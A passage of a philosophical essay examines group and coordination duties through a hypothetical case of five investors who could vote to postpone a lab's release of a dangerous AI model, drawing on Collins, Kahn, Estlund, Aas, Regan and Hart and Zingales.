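Collins rejects six arguments for giving duties to combinations and coalitions. As she explains in *Precis of Group Duties*, this does not show that such groups cannot have duties. So she also argues that only something able to make decisions can have duties, and that groups which are not agents cannot make decisions.

Collins distinguishes fulfilling a duty from merely behaving as it requires. A trained dog may be reliably gentle, but it acts for treats or approval and earns no moral credit. Fulfilling a duty does earn credit, which Collins thinks requires a decision that reflects the reasons behind the duty. Since nothing can have duties unless it can fulfil at least one, she concludes that only something able to decide can have duties.

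In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson argues that someone can deserve credit without having made a decision. A destitute woman who returns a stranger's wallet without considering keeping it deserves praise for not stealing, although she never decided not to steal. In another of his examples, strangers on a beach rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, each taking cues from those nearby. The group seems to deserve praise, although it never adopted a decision-making procedure. In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins answers that the woman earns moral praise only if her earlier decisions helped to make her that kind of person. Each person in the chain made decisions, but she thinks the group made none.

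Björnsson also points out that strangers can easily decide together, since one can suggest a plan and the others can agree to it. Collins replies that a group with duties must already have a procedure, because without one it has no beliefs and intentions of its own for a decision to guide. This may be a good reason to deny that the five investors have a duty as a group, but it gives no investor a reason to do nothing, because Collins thinks each member can have a duty to help create the procedure that the group lacks.

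### The investors before and after an agreement

If each of the five investors wants only a good return on its own stake, they are a combination, like the bankers. But they own parts of the same lab, so they may openly share the goal of seeing it prosper. If they are also disposed to work together towards that goal, they are what Collins calls a non-moral coalition, whose shared goal is something other than the morally important outcome. Collins thinks each member of such a coalition should presume that the others will keep pursuing the shared goal, and on that basis do its best to bring about the morally important outcome. D should therefore presume that the others want the lab to release its profitable model.

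This presumption could keep everyone silent. Collins accepts that if all the members reason this way, each may believe the others still hold a goal that everyone has abandoned. All five investors might privately favour a delay without knowing that the others do too. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that members should make the presumption only if they have reason to think the others are not revising their goals, and D can find out whether they are by asking them.

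Whether the investors are a collective or a coalition after signing an agreement depends on its terms. Suppose A, B and C agree that all three will vote however a majority of them decides. They are then a collective, because each has bound itself to a result it might not have chosen and casts its votes on the group's behalf. Firms can be members of a collective, since Collins thinks companies that fix prices together can be one. If each investor instead signs a separate promise to vote for the postponement, they have only made matching decisions and are better described as a coalition. They might also become a collective before signing anything, if they settle the terms by talking until all agree.

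Only the signatories belong to the collective. A, B and C together have 75 votes, enough to secure the postponement, so their group can have a duty to secure it. C, D and E together have 45. A group can't have a duty to do something it is unable to do, so theirs could have at most a duty to try to recruit A or B.

Schwenkenbecher doubts that a few words should determine whether a group has a duty of its own. When a friend fell from her horse on a trail ride, Schwenkenbecher tended to her and the third rider held the horses. On her reading of Collins, the two helpers were a collective with a duty of its own if one of them said who should do what, but only a coalition if they coordinated with glances. Collins replies that the three conditions matter, rather than speech, and that the riders may have been a collective since the start of the ride. The dispute has little bearing on D, because in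 either case D should take the steps that would turn the investors into a collective.

### The duty and its conditions

According to Collins, saying that an unorganised group ought to do something is best understood as saying that each member has a coordination duty, a duty to take steps towards the outcome while responding to what the others do. If forming a collective is the best way to secure the outcome, it is a duty to organise, which she calls a collectivisation duty. She introduced the idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), where she describes individual duties to take steps towards forming a collective, which then acquires the duty to act. When people can succeed without a procedure, they need only adjust to one another. If A and C had publicly promised their 50 votes to a resolution, D would have nothing to organise and would only need to vote in favour.

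In Björnsson's summary, the members of an unorganised group have coordination duties only if the outcome is important, the group can produce it and is best placed to do so, and the members would succeed if they all did these duties. Collins adds that the steps must not be unreasonably burdensome. The five investors meet most of these conditions by assumption, but they are less obviously best placed, since the lab could postpone the release itself far more easily.

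In a review of Collins's *Group Duties*, Gendreau (2020) takes the condition to be that no other group is better able to meet the moral demand. On that reading the investors might owe nothing, because the lab is better able to meet it. Schwenkenbecher quotes a different version from the same page of the book, which requires that "no other group will do so in a better way". The investors could still have a duty under this version, because a lab that is about to release the model will not postpone it. This version is more sensible, since otherwise the duty would vanish whenever the party best able to prevent a harm was the one about to cause it. The investors would still have no need to organise a delay if a regulator had already ordered one.

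### Two other grounds for the duty

All five investors rely in their defence on the fact that none of them had control. In *The Duty to Join Forces* (2019), the philosopher Frank Hindriks accepts that someone who cannot prevent a harm alone has no obligation to prevent it. But he argues that in many such cases she has a duty to approach others, convince them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort with them. Even if D's 15 votes could not have stopped the release, D may have failed in a duty to approach the other investors.

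In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks argues that a person has an obligation to contribute only if success is likely enough and she can raise its probability by an appropriate amount. Suppose the resolution has a 5% chance of passing if D does nothing, 6% if D merely announces that it will vote in favour, and 25% if D spends a month talking to A and C. D's vote alone hardly matters, but talking to the other two raises the chance by 20 percentage points.

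Hindriks holds that once enough investors have agreed to act, they have a collective obligation to prevent the harm, which falls on the group itself. Collins would accept this only if the investors had a procedure for making decisions as a group.

In *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, the political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2019) discusses structural injustice, which many people help to sustain. She argues that those who are likely to contribute to it in the future have a precautionary duty now to prevent their own contribution, by acting responsively with a view to forming a collective that can end the injustice.

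Kahn's and Collins's grounds for the duty apply to different investors. Collins relies on ability, so her account could also cover a chip supplier with no shares, if it belonged to a group well placed to restrain the lab. Kahn's account covers investors whose money would help to produce the dangerous model. It applies less clearly to an investor that bought its shares from another shareholder, because the lab received nothing from that purchase. Where Kahn's account does apply, it is harder to dismiss, since even people who think investors have no duty to rescue strangers usually accept that investors should not help to harm them.

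Organising takes time, and Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adds a second duty for emergencies. If serious harm is imminent and a collective solution would come too late, people should refrain from acts that help to cause it, provided the outcome is not yet settled and enough of them could prevent the harm by refraining. A week before the release, D might decline to join a funding round that would pay for the launch, while continuing to approach the others.

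### What D should do

D needs at least two of A, B and C on its side, because with E and only one of them it would have at most 55 votes. If the release is six weeks away, D's duty to organise involves five steps.

1. Find out what the others think. D asks each of them what it knows about the risk, whether it would support a delay, and what would change its mind.
2. Propose a specific restraint. D circulates the text of a resolution to postpone the release for three months, since nobody can vote for "greater caution".
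3. Offer a commitment. D promises in writing to vote for the resolution if enough of the others will.
4. Help to build a procedure. D suggests how the supporters will decide if the lab offers a compromise, and pays its share of the legal work, including advice on disclosure and antitrust rules.
5. Vote. D casts its 15 votes as it promised and checks that the lab complies.

Kahn also puts investigation first, because nobody can fully specify a coordination duty in advance. D's next step should depend on what it learns. If B says it would support an outside test but not a delay, D should consider proposing the test. If D finds that a delay would only let a less careful lab release a similar model first, it may drop its proposal for a delay.

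The third step follows from Collins's claim that each member should do what it reasonably can "to make it reasonable for the others to believe" that it will do its part if they do theirs. Schwenkenbecher likewise observes that mutual reassurance is often the key to success in groups of manageable size.

The fourth step may be unnecessary if the resolution is simple and the vote is near, but it is important when the facts may change. For example, if the lab offers to delay for two weeks and pay for an outside test, investors who have only promised to support a three-month delay have no agreed way to respond, and the lab can negotiate with each of them separately.

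### A conditional pledge

D could commit in one sentence by saying, "I vote for delay if signatories hold 60 votes." Suppose A has already signed, B and E oppose the delay, and C and D are undecided. A, C and D together have 65 votes, so the resolution needs all three. As in the assurance game, the delay is worth $6 million each to C and D, and supporting it costs each $4 million.

Without the pledge, D risks paying $4 million for nothing, so it supports the resolution only if it is more than two thirds sure that C will too. With the pledge, D's promise takes effect only if C also signs. The table lists D's net gain first, then C's, in millions of dollars.

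| | C signs | C does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| D signs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| D does not sign | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

D can't lose by signing, and it gains if C also signs. If signing cost $100,000 in legal fees, D's expected gain in millions of dollars would be 2*p* − 0.1, where *p* is the probability that C signs. D would then expect to gain from signing even if *p* were only a little more than 5%.

The calculation assumes that D incurs the $4 million cost only when the pledge takes effect. But part of that sum represents goodwill with the lab's management, which D might lose as soon as the lab heard that D had signed. A lawyer could prevent this by holding the signatures and revealing the names only once the signatories together hold 60 votes. Making the pledge depend on signatures also matters because if each investor promised to vote only after the others had voted, they could all wait indefinitely.

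The pledge also weakens the excuse that one investor's support would have made no difference. Suppose C, D and E sign first, which gives 45 votes. A's signature would bring the total to 75, or B's would bring it to 70. If neither signs, either could have secured the postponement by signing, provided that the signatories kept their word.

However, the pledge still gives A and B a reason to wait for each other. If a postponement is worth $6 million to each and support costs $4 million, an investor that signs alone gains $2 million and the other gains $6 million. Each would sign if it were sure the other would not, but would prefer that the other sign. Having the pledge take effect only when all five have signed could remove this reason to wait, but a single refusal would then block it.

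The pledge also doesn't guarantee that signatories keep their promises. If three investors sign and one breaks its word, the resolution fails, because no two investors have 60 votes between them, and the two who kept their word are left worse off. A binding contract that lets a trustee cast the votes would solve this, but an investor that wants the lab to release the model won't sign one.

### Who should move first

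If all five investors have the duty, each might wait for another to begin. Collins considers an emergency in which three people are present and only two need to help. While it is unclear who should stay out of the way, she says, each has "a duty to act until enough people are acting". By the same reasoning, D must write even though A is larger, and A must write even though D might do so first. Little is lost if they both write at once.

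A larger stake still strengthens an investor's duty to organise. A belongs to five of the six groups of three that can pass the resolution, and D to only three, so a proposal from A is more likely than one from D to attract partners who think it can succeed. If A also supplied the most money, it bears the most responsibility on Kahn's account.

But the duty should not fall only on the smallest group of investors who could succeed. Kahn describes a lake into which 20 agents release one chemical, 30 a second and 40 a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. A principle proposed by the philosopher Derek Parfit would require only the 20 to stop, since they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. Kahn objects that the six would still die if just one of the 20 disobeyed, and that it seems unfair to burden only this group. Likewise,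 one refusal would defeat the resolution if only B, C and D had to support it, but if all five have to, any one of them can fail and the rest still have at least 70 votes.

An investor's information can matter more than the size of its stake. Suppose D employs engineers who have studied the lab's tests and found a danger that the other investors have missed. The others have no reason to organise against a danger they do not know about, so D must first tell them what it may lawfully share. Schwenkenbecher holds that what people ought to do depends on what they know or can know. Collins is concerned with objective duties, which do not depend on knowledge. Someone who pours poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing that it is gin, breaches such a duty without being blameworthy. Collins can likewise say that A failed in a duty but does not deserve blame if it could not have known of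 the danger, whereas D, which did know, cannot be excused on that ground.

A board seat adds a different kind of duty. The lab is a collective, and Collins holds that when a collective has a duty, its members have duties to use their roles to help it comply. If B has chosen one of the lab's directors, that director should ask for a risk assessment and put the postponement on the board's agenda. This duty belongs to the director, and the director cannot simply pass confidential reports to B. Unlike D, though, B can ask the director to raise the matter. Investors that vote on the lab's affairs arguably have roles in it too, though much smaller ones.

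### A goal without a part to play

Some philosophers object that large collective duties fail to guide action. If everyone in the world is told that they ought together to end poverty, they know the goal but not whether to give money, join a political party or campaign for new laws. On this view, a duty guides action only if it is clear what type of act each person should perform. A state or company can make this clear by assigning tasks, but an unorganised population cannot. Schulz's *Und was ist meine Rolle?* ("And what is my part?") also treats the relation between collective and individual duties as a systematic problem.

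The objection is weak when applied to the five investors' votes, because each has one vote to cast on a resolution that the contract already describes. It is stronger before the vote, because D cannot work out from "the five ought to postpone the release" whether to draft the resolution, pay for research or wait for a letter. The duty to organise fills this gap by giving every investor the same first task, which is to contact the others. They can then divide the remaining work. D still has to choose between writing and telephoning, but no duty specifies every detail of an act.

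A critic can fairly reply that "reasonable steps" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether D must spend $50,000 or $4 million, or how many times it must ask. But a parent's duty to look after a child's health is vague in the same way, and nobody thinks that duty is empty. The type of act required of D is clear enough, even if how much it must do is uncertain.

The objection is much stronger for the thousands of people who buy a lab's shares on a stock exchange. They cannot easily contact one another, and Schwenkenbecher notes that members of large unstructured groups may not even know who the other members are. A small shareholder might reasonably do no more than support a resolution that someone else has proposed.

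### When D has done enough

D's duty to bring about the postponement ends when the lab postpones the release or someone else removes the danger. It may also end earlier, if every further step would be too burdensome or have no realistic chance of success. Coordination duties do not require anyone to succeed at something that depends on other people's cooperation, which Kahn regards as an advantage. D can therefore fulfil its duty even if the lab releases the model. Conversely, if A, B and C pass the resolution while D ignores their letters, D has not done its part, even though the public is safe.

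Kahn also thinks the duty continues after people have set up a body to prevent the harm, but becomes a duty to monitor that body. If the investors sign a lasting voting agreement, D should watch how they use it, since they might later use the same votes to remove a safeguard.

An attempt to organise is sincere, rather than a gesture, if an investor with D's information and resources that wanted the resolution to pass would have acted the same way. If D writes only to E, that is a gesture, because together they have only 25 votes. The same is true if D writes to everyone the evening before the release, or signs a pledge that needs all 100 votes knowing that B has refused. A public statement urging the lab to take safety seriously may be sincere, but it is a poor substitute for asking A and C how they will vote.

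If D sends good letters in good time only to improve its reputation, it has still done what the people at risk can demand of it. On Collins's account, D has performed its duty without fulfilling it, so it has earned no moral credit.

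## Unwilling partners: what an investor owes when the others refuse

D's duty to organise depended on the other investors being open to persuasion. Suppose instead that A, B and C have decided to let the lab release the model, whatever D does. Under premise 3, D ought to take the steps open to it, but no step now leads to 60 votes. If that frees D to do nothing, A, B and C could each claim the same freedom because the other two refuse to act. Investors would then have the weakest duties when they are least willing to act.

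### Slice and Patch

In *Prime Justice*, David Estlund (2017) describes a patient who will die painlessly unless Dr Slice cuts and Dr Patch stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor is going to play golf whether or not the other attends to the patient.

Slice ought not to cut, because Patch will not be there to stitch and the cut would only make the death worse. Patch has no wound to stitch, so he might as well play golf too. Given what the other does, each doctor makes the best choice open to him, and the patient dies needlessly. Estlund draws out three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

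1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. Neither doctor had an obligation to act differently.

It doesn't help to say that each doctor ought to act if the other does. Neither acts, so neither breaks that conditional duty.

B and C are in a similar position in the assurance game, where the resolution needs both of them. If either knows that the other will refuse, its own support costs $4 million and achieves nothing. Their excuse is a little weaker than the doctors', because a lone supporter wastes its own money, while a lone surgeon tortures the patient.

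Estlund left the puzzle open in 2017. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) summarises his answer, which is to give up the second claim. He proposes a "Plural Requirement" that S does one thing and T another. It holds when S's acting would oblige T to act, and vice versa, and it ought to be the case that both act. Because this requirement is nobody's obligation, the patient's death is a moral failure that no agent committed, and the same would be true of B and C's failure to postpone the release. That is awkward for anyone who wants to hold investors to account, because the people at risk would have a complaint but nobody to bring it against.

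However, Estlund does not accept a person's own unwillingness as an excuse. He imagines Bill, who is so selfish that he can't bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish. Bill could easily take it to the kerb, so he is still required to. The same applies to anyone else who offers this excuse, even if everyone does. C's unwillingness to support the resolution therefore never excuses C, and the only puzzle is whether it excuses B.

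Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, at least identify who the requirement applies to. They argue that two people can have an option together that neither has alone. Suppose two rowing partners are so contrary that if either tries to move the boat forward, the other stops rowing. Neither can row it forward, but both together can, because they would succeed if both meant to. What a pair ought to do depends on the pair's options. Slice and Patch's best option is to operate, so together they ought to operate, although Slice ought not to cut and Patch ought not to stitch. Likewise, B and C together ought to support the postponement, but this still leaves neither individually at fault.

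### Standing ready

Slice and Patch would each have played golf even if the other had gone to the hospital, so neither stayed away because of the other's refusal. This suggests that each is at fault for being unwilling. Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, holds that other people's unwillingness excuses someone who was genuinely willing to do her part if they did theirs. But when everyone is unwilling, they cannot all use one another's unwillingness as an excuse.

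Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, turns this thought into a rule. He starts from Holly Lawford-Smith's proposal that each member of a group with a duty ought to do her part unless she reasonably believes that too few others will do theirs. Aas tests it on the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Suppose only the guards can stop his atrocities, they can do so only by killing him together, and surveillance prevents them from conspiring. A guard who strikes first and gets no help will suffer horribly. Each guard knows that the others are probably as revolted as he is, so he cannot reasonably believe that they would hold back, but he cannot count on them either. Demanding that he strike first would be too much, so reasonable doubt about whether the others will help should be enough to excuse him.

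Aas then changes the case so that some of the guards would hold back even if an attempt were going well. These guards have the same doubts as their braver colleagues, but they have not done all they should. He concludes that a member must do her part unless she both reasonably doubts that the others will act and is prepared to act if she becomes sure enough that they will. In practice, he argues, this amounts to a duty to be ready to do one's part if others will do theirs.

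By this rule, Slice and Patch both did wrong because neither was ready to operate with the other. Neither had to operate alone, so we can reject Estlund's third claim without requiring a pointless incision. The rule also distinguishes between investors who vote the same way. If A, B and C would refuse whatever anyone else did, none of them can use the other two's refusal as an excuse. D would support the resolution if two of them did, so it has an excuse for not spending $4 million on a hopeless vote.

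Estlund could still raise a harder case, in which both doctors are ready but a forged message convinces each that the other has left the country. Neither deserves blame or violates Aas's rule, yet the patient dies when two willing surgeons could have saved him. Anyone who thinks this is morally wrong, and not just unfortunate, still needs something like a Plural Requirement. For investors, the more pressing question is usually whether they were ready at all.

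If investors can postpone a release only by telling one another what they would support, then being ready to postpone it, in Aas's sense, includes being willing to say so. Similarly, a customer who ought to be willing to pay at a restaurant that takes only cash ought to be willing to pay cash. Aas thinks readiness explains what is wrong when everyone refuses better than Stephanie Collins's duty to organise does. Suppose a swimmer drowns because everyone on the beach is too lazy to form a human chain. Nobody could have organised such people, so it is hard to see why anyone had a duty to try. Aas instead faults them for being unwilling to help even if others would. His objection is fair if nothing could have overcome their laziness, but people on a beach seldom know that about one another until someone has tried to organise them.

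Readiness can also fail if B and C each wait for the other to act first. According to Aas, Goodin therefore argues that each must also be willing to act once the other is willing on the same terms. A conditional pledge that takes effect when signed meets this requirement.

### Evidence that a firm was ready

It is hard to know what Slice would have done if Patch had cancelled his golf. A firm's readiness is easier to check, because a firm normally has to approve a vote, set aside money and instruct lawyers before it can act, and these steps leave records. If D was ready to support the postponement, we would expect to find a decision by its investment committee to vote in favour if the resolution had a realistic chance, a message telling the other investors so, and prompt answers to any proposals they made. These records need to date from before the disaster, because a memo that D wrote in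 the week after it is evidence of good legal advice rather than of readiness.

D's terms matter too. "We will support a delay if A and C do" is a real offer, because A and C have 50 votes and D's 15 would carry the resolution. "We will support a delay if there is a consensus among investors" commits D to nothing as long as one investor objects. D's behavior when its condition came closer to being met is also useful evidence. If A wavered and D promptly telephoned, D was probably ready to support a delay, but if D stopped returning calls at that point, it probably was not.

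Silence is harder to interpret. E might have been willing but kept quiet because nobody asked. With only 10 votes, it had some reason to expect a larger investor to take the lead. But messaging the four other firms would have taken almost no effort, and E, unlike Caligula's guards, had no surveillance to fear. If it never sent a message, its claim to have been ready is weak.

### Cooperating with whoever will

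Aas's rule does not specify what D should do in the meantime. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) gives a fuller answer. Regan is a utilitarian in the broad sense that he judges conduct by its consequences. In his main example, two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button, and the table gives the total good that results.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
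| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, since pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. So neither has done wrong according to act utilitarianism, which requires each person to choose the act with the best consequences, even though the total would have been 10 if both had pushed.

Regan proposes instead that each agent should first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in bringing about the best results. The agent should then do his part in the best plan that group can carry out, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If both follow this rule, both push. If Poof selfishly refuses, Whiff should not push either, and the total is 6. Although the two then behave identically, Regan holds Poof entirely responsible for the failure to cooperate, because only Whiff was willing.

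Cooperation can also fail through a mistake. If Poof is well-meaning but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish, Poof will not push, and Whiff can only do what is best given that. Investors who assume that all the others care only about profit may be making Poof's mistake.

D can follow the two steps however many partners it finds. If A and C are willing, the best plan is to pass the resolution with 65 votes. If only E is willing, D and E have only 25 votes, and a vote they are bound to lose is probably a poor use of their money. They might do more good by paying for an independent test of the model and showing A the results. D can follow the steps without accepting Regan's view that people must always produce the best consequences possible, which could require D to bear far more than a moderate cost.

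Finding partners takes time. In the discussion below *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, a reader imagines that the button works too briefly for Whiff or Poof to find out whether the other is willing. The reader argues that anyone who insists on finding out first will never push, so guessing gives them a better chance. The post's author replies that Regan's rule requires a correct belief about who will cooperate, not a long inquiry. Three days before a release, D should telephone A and C rather than commission a study of their intentions.

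### The plea of making no difference

A, B, C and E may all say that their votes would have made no difference. A standard reply is that an investor rarely knows this in advance, and even a small chance of preventing a great harm can be worth a lot.

Suppose the release carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and postponing it would remove 80% of that risk. Postponement would then prevent 80 expected deaths. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the postponement is worth $800 million to the public. Supporting it costs an investor $4 million, which is worthwhile if that support has more than a 0.5% chance of deciding whether the release is postponed.

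If the others vote at random, every investor easily passes this test. A is decisive in 8 of the 16 combinations (50%), so its support prevents 40 expected deaths. E is decisive in only 2 (12.5%), but its support still prevents 10 expected deaths, which is worth $100 million, or 25 times what that support costs.

Real investors do not decide by coin toss, so the next table shows the results when each of the other four supports the resolution with a probability below one half, independently of the rest.

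| Chance that each other investor supports | A is decisive | Deaths A's support prevents | E is decisive | Deaths E's support prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 12.5% | 10 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 3.5 | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

At 10%, even E's support is worth about $13 million, which is still more than it costs. At 1%, A's support is worth about $400,000 and E's about $160,000, far less than $4 million. The figures fall so steeply because neither investor can be decisive unless at least two others support the resolution, and two unlikely events rarely happen together. If the others are certain to refuse, the expected benefit of a vote is zero, however many lives are at stake.

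The reply therefore works against an investor that was unsure what the others would do, but not against one that knew they would refuse. So it matters how the investor knew. Talking to the others also has expected value. In the earlier example, a month of talks with A and C raised the chance of a postponement from 5% to 25%, which at these stakes would prevent 16 deaths in expectation. An investor that never asked the others cannot justify this by the low expected value of its vote.

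Some philosophers would count contributions differently. Regan describes a benefit that needs the participation of 60 agents out of 100, when 80 are taking part. On the usual approach, no participant makes a difference, because 79 would have been enough. Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others a different approach, which credits each participant with one eightieth of the benefit. On that approach, if all five investors voted for the postponement and no single vote was decisive, each would still get a share of the credit. The approach doesn't help when the resolution fails, because there is no benefit to divide.

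Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, objects to the way the plea frames the question. One person's greenhouse gas emissions may have no discernible effect on the climate, so a duty to reduce them looks baseless when judged on its own. Schulz argues that the duty may follow from a collective duty to limit climate change, and that we should judge it as a contribution to that. So A cannot dismiss its duty to support the postponement merely because its 30 votes fall short of 60. But it does not follow that A must make sacrifices to contribute when it knows the others never will, and in that case its readiness to join them matters more than its vote.

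### When one more investor would be enough

Often only some of the investors refuse. Suppose A and B already support the postponement, with 55 votes, and C, D and E have not committed. Any one of the three would add enough votes to pass the resolution. If C and D hold back, even E's votes are certain to decide the outcome, and E can prevent all 80 expected deaths for $4 million. At least one of the three must therefore act.

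It does not follow that all three must. Mellor and Shea describe Amy and Brad, whose grandmother has dementia and becomes upset if more than one relative visits on the same day. Each has booked a day at a spa and knows that the other has too. Amy ought to visit, because otherwise nobody will, and Brad ought to visit for the same reason, but it is false that they ought to both visit. The position of C, D and E is much the same, except that an unneeded supporter would waste $4 million rather than upset anyone.

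Schulz argues that a collective duty typically leaves open which of these investors should act. If the guests at a birthday party together have a claim to the whole cake, nobody yet knows how big a slice to take. Dividing a duty likewise requires what he calls a distributive scheme, which brings in moral assumptions of its own. If the largest investor should act, the answer is C. If the one with the least to lose should act, it may be E, provided E does no other business with the lab and so has little goodwill to lose. A lottery would give each an equal chance of being chosen.

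A sensible scheme for these three is for the investor with the lowest costs to support the resolution and the other two to help pay for it. If E's support costs $4 million, C and D could each pay E a third of that, so that all three each bear about $1.33 million. If they cannot agree on this, they need a default, such as giving C until Monday to commit, D until Wednesday and E until Friday.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) models a similar sequence. Four bystanders reach a car accident one after another, and three victims need help. The first and third bystanders each help a victim, while the second and fourth do not. The model assigns full responsibility to the fourth, who knows that the last victim depends on her, whereas the second could still hope that others would step in. By Friday, nobody else is left who might step in for E, but C and D still should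 not have relied on E to act so that they could avoid the expense.

### Taking up the slack

Suppose the three draw lots, C loses, and C then refuses to support the resolution. If E steps in, it is taking up the slack, which means doing more than its fair share because C has not done its own. Some philosophers think E does not have to step in.

Liam Murphy regards beneficence, the duty to promote other people's good, as a joint project. He thinks it never requires a person to sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their part. If C had kept to the result of the draw, E would have paid nothing, so by Murphy's principle E may refuse to pay $4 million now. In a familiar example, two people can each easily save one of two drowning children, and one of them walks away. Murphy accepts the harsh result that the other has done her share once she has saved one child, and that beneficence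 does not require her to save the second. He thinks her stopping there horrifies us because of what it reveals about her character.

In a chapter of *Justice for Earthlings* (2013), David Miller similarly argues that justice requires people to do only their fair share, and that the victims' remaining claim is against those who did not do theirs. He thinks there may be humanitarian reasons to do more, but that these do not justify compelling anyone to do it.

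Anja Karnein replies that whether the victims get help should not depend on fairness among the people who share the duty. If C defaults, E has a complaint against C. E can pursue it after the postponement, but should not settle it by leaving people who have done nothing wrong at risk. Zofia Stemplowska goes further than Miller in arguing that justice itself can require people to do more than their fair share. Somebody has to bear the burden of C's default, and leaving it with the people at risk is hardly fairer than leaving it with E.

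These replies are more convincing than the limits when the stakes are so unequal. C causes the unfairness to E and wrongs both E and the public, and letting E refuse corrects neither wrong. Murphy's limit also depends heavily on the scheme that happens to be in place. If the investors had planned for all five to support the resolution at $4 million each, E's fair share would already be $4 million, and its support would not count as taking up slack. It is hard to believe that 80 expected deaths could depend on whether the investors had planned for five supporters or drawn lots for a third.

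The size of the burden still limits E's duty. If replacing C would cost E $400 million and ruin it, E could refuse on that ground, just as it could if C had never existed. Murphy also restricts his principle to beneficence, so an investor whose own money is paying for the dangerous model cannot use that principle to escape the separate duty not to help cause harm.

### Acting alone, and when it backfires

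Finally, suppose D has asked everyone, and A, B and C still refuse. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, argues that there is sometimes a reason to play one's part in a worthwhile group action even if the others are unwilling. Such a reason can be outweighed. Slice's incision, for example, would have been his part in a worthwhile group action, but it would have been cruel. If D loses nothing by voting for the postponement, the reason may be enough to justify the vote, but it is a weak reason to spend $4 million on an effort that will fail.

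D has other options that need no partners. It can publicly oppose the release and explain why, give a regulator whatever information it lawfully can, or pay for an outside test. The value of these options depends mainly on how they affect people who have more power than D. If a public statement raised the chance of a postponement by one percentage point, it would prevent 0.8 expected deaths, worth $8 million at the earlier rate. If the statement instead annoyed A and lowered the chance by a point, it would do as much harm.

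Public dissent can backfire in other ways. The lab might stop sharing its test results with D, and D would then lose the knowledge that made its warnings worth hearing. If D forces a resolution to a vote too early, it might get only D's own 15 votes and persuade anyone who was wavering that the cause is hopeless. D should therefore normally try private persuasion first, and go public when that fails or time is running out.

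Estlund borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, and it helps to explain how long D should hold back. The professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. Since he will not write it, he arguably ought to decline, but only because he is going to fail in his duty. In the same way, D may have good reason not to force a vote while A, B and C refuse. That reason disappears as soon as two of them change their minds, which favours reversible steps.

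Selling its shares is the hardest step for D to reverse, and it gives D's votes to the buyer. If the buyer always sides with the lab's management, only three of the six winning trios remain: A, B and C; A, B and E; and A, C and E. All of them include A, because B, C and E have only 55 votes between them, so selling in protest would give A a veto over any future attempt to restrain the lab.

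## Objections from the investor's position

The argument so far would apply to any five agents with the same votes. But investors manage other people's money, and they usually buy shares to make a profit. They also hold no public office, although their decisions could affect millions of people. These facts might cancel or narrow the duty to organise.

### Other people's money

Suppose D invests the retirement savings of 100,000 people. Supporting the postponement costs D $4 million, or $40 per saver. D's managers may think this a small price for helping to prevent 80 expected deaths, but the money belongs to the savers, who hired D to provide their pensions.

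American law gives this objection some support. ERISA, the main federal statute on private pension plans, requires managers to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits to members, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means financial benefits. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales 2022) explains that ERISA also covers those who run workplace retirement accounts. A fund that openly gave up returns for the public's sake would risk losing all those accounts at once. Four of the five largest mutual fund groups had also made their own commitments to promote economic or shareholder value.

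Corporate investors have more freedom. If B is a technology company, its directors owe duties to B's shareholders, and a Delaware court ruled in 2010 that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for shareholders. But courts rarely second-guess a business decision unless the directors had a conflict of interest, so B's board could defend a delay as a way to protect B's reputation. Hart and Zingales dislike this defence because it can require managers to pretend that an ethical decision was a financial one.

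In an earlier paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales deny that owners want only money. They start from the economist Milton Friedman's view that companies should earn what they lawfully can and let their owners spend it on good causes. This works for charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as easily as the company can donate the profit. It fails when the company cannot make the profit without causing the harm. If the lab releases the model and an accident follows, D's savers can't use their extra $40 to undo it. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which includes the shareholders' concern for other people.

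In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. When she votes, she supports the less harmful option if

λ > profit given up ÷ harm avoided.

In one example, a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean option gives up $50 of profit to prevent $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for it only if her λ is above 50 ÷ 60, or five sixths. If all five investors support the postponement, they give up $20 million to prevent harm estimated earlier at $800 million, so a saver would vote for it if her λ were above 20 ÷ 800, or 2.5%.

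Share prices can fail to reflect such preferences. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder that plans to pollute offers $120 a share and announces that, once it has a majority, it will pay the remaining shareholders only $110. A small shareholder is better off selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she can buy her share back for $100, and if it succeeds, she has $120 instead of $110. So everyone sells, even if most would have voted against the bid. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". American law now makes such two-price offers difficult, but Hart and Zingales think that managers who believe they may pursue only market value still cause some drift.

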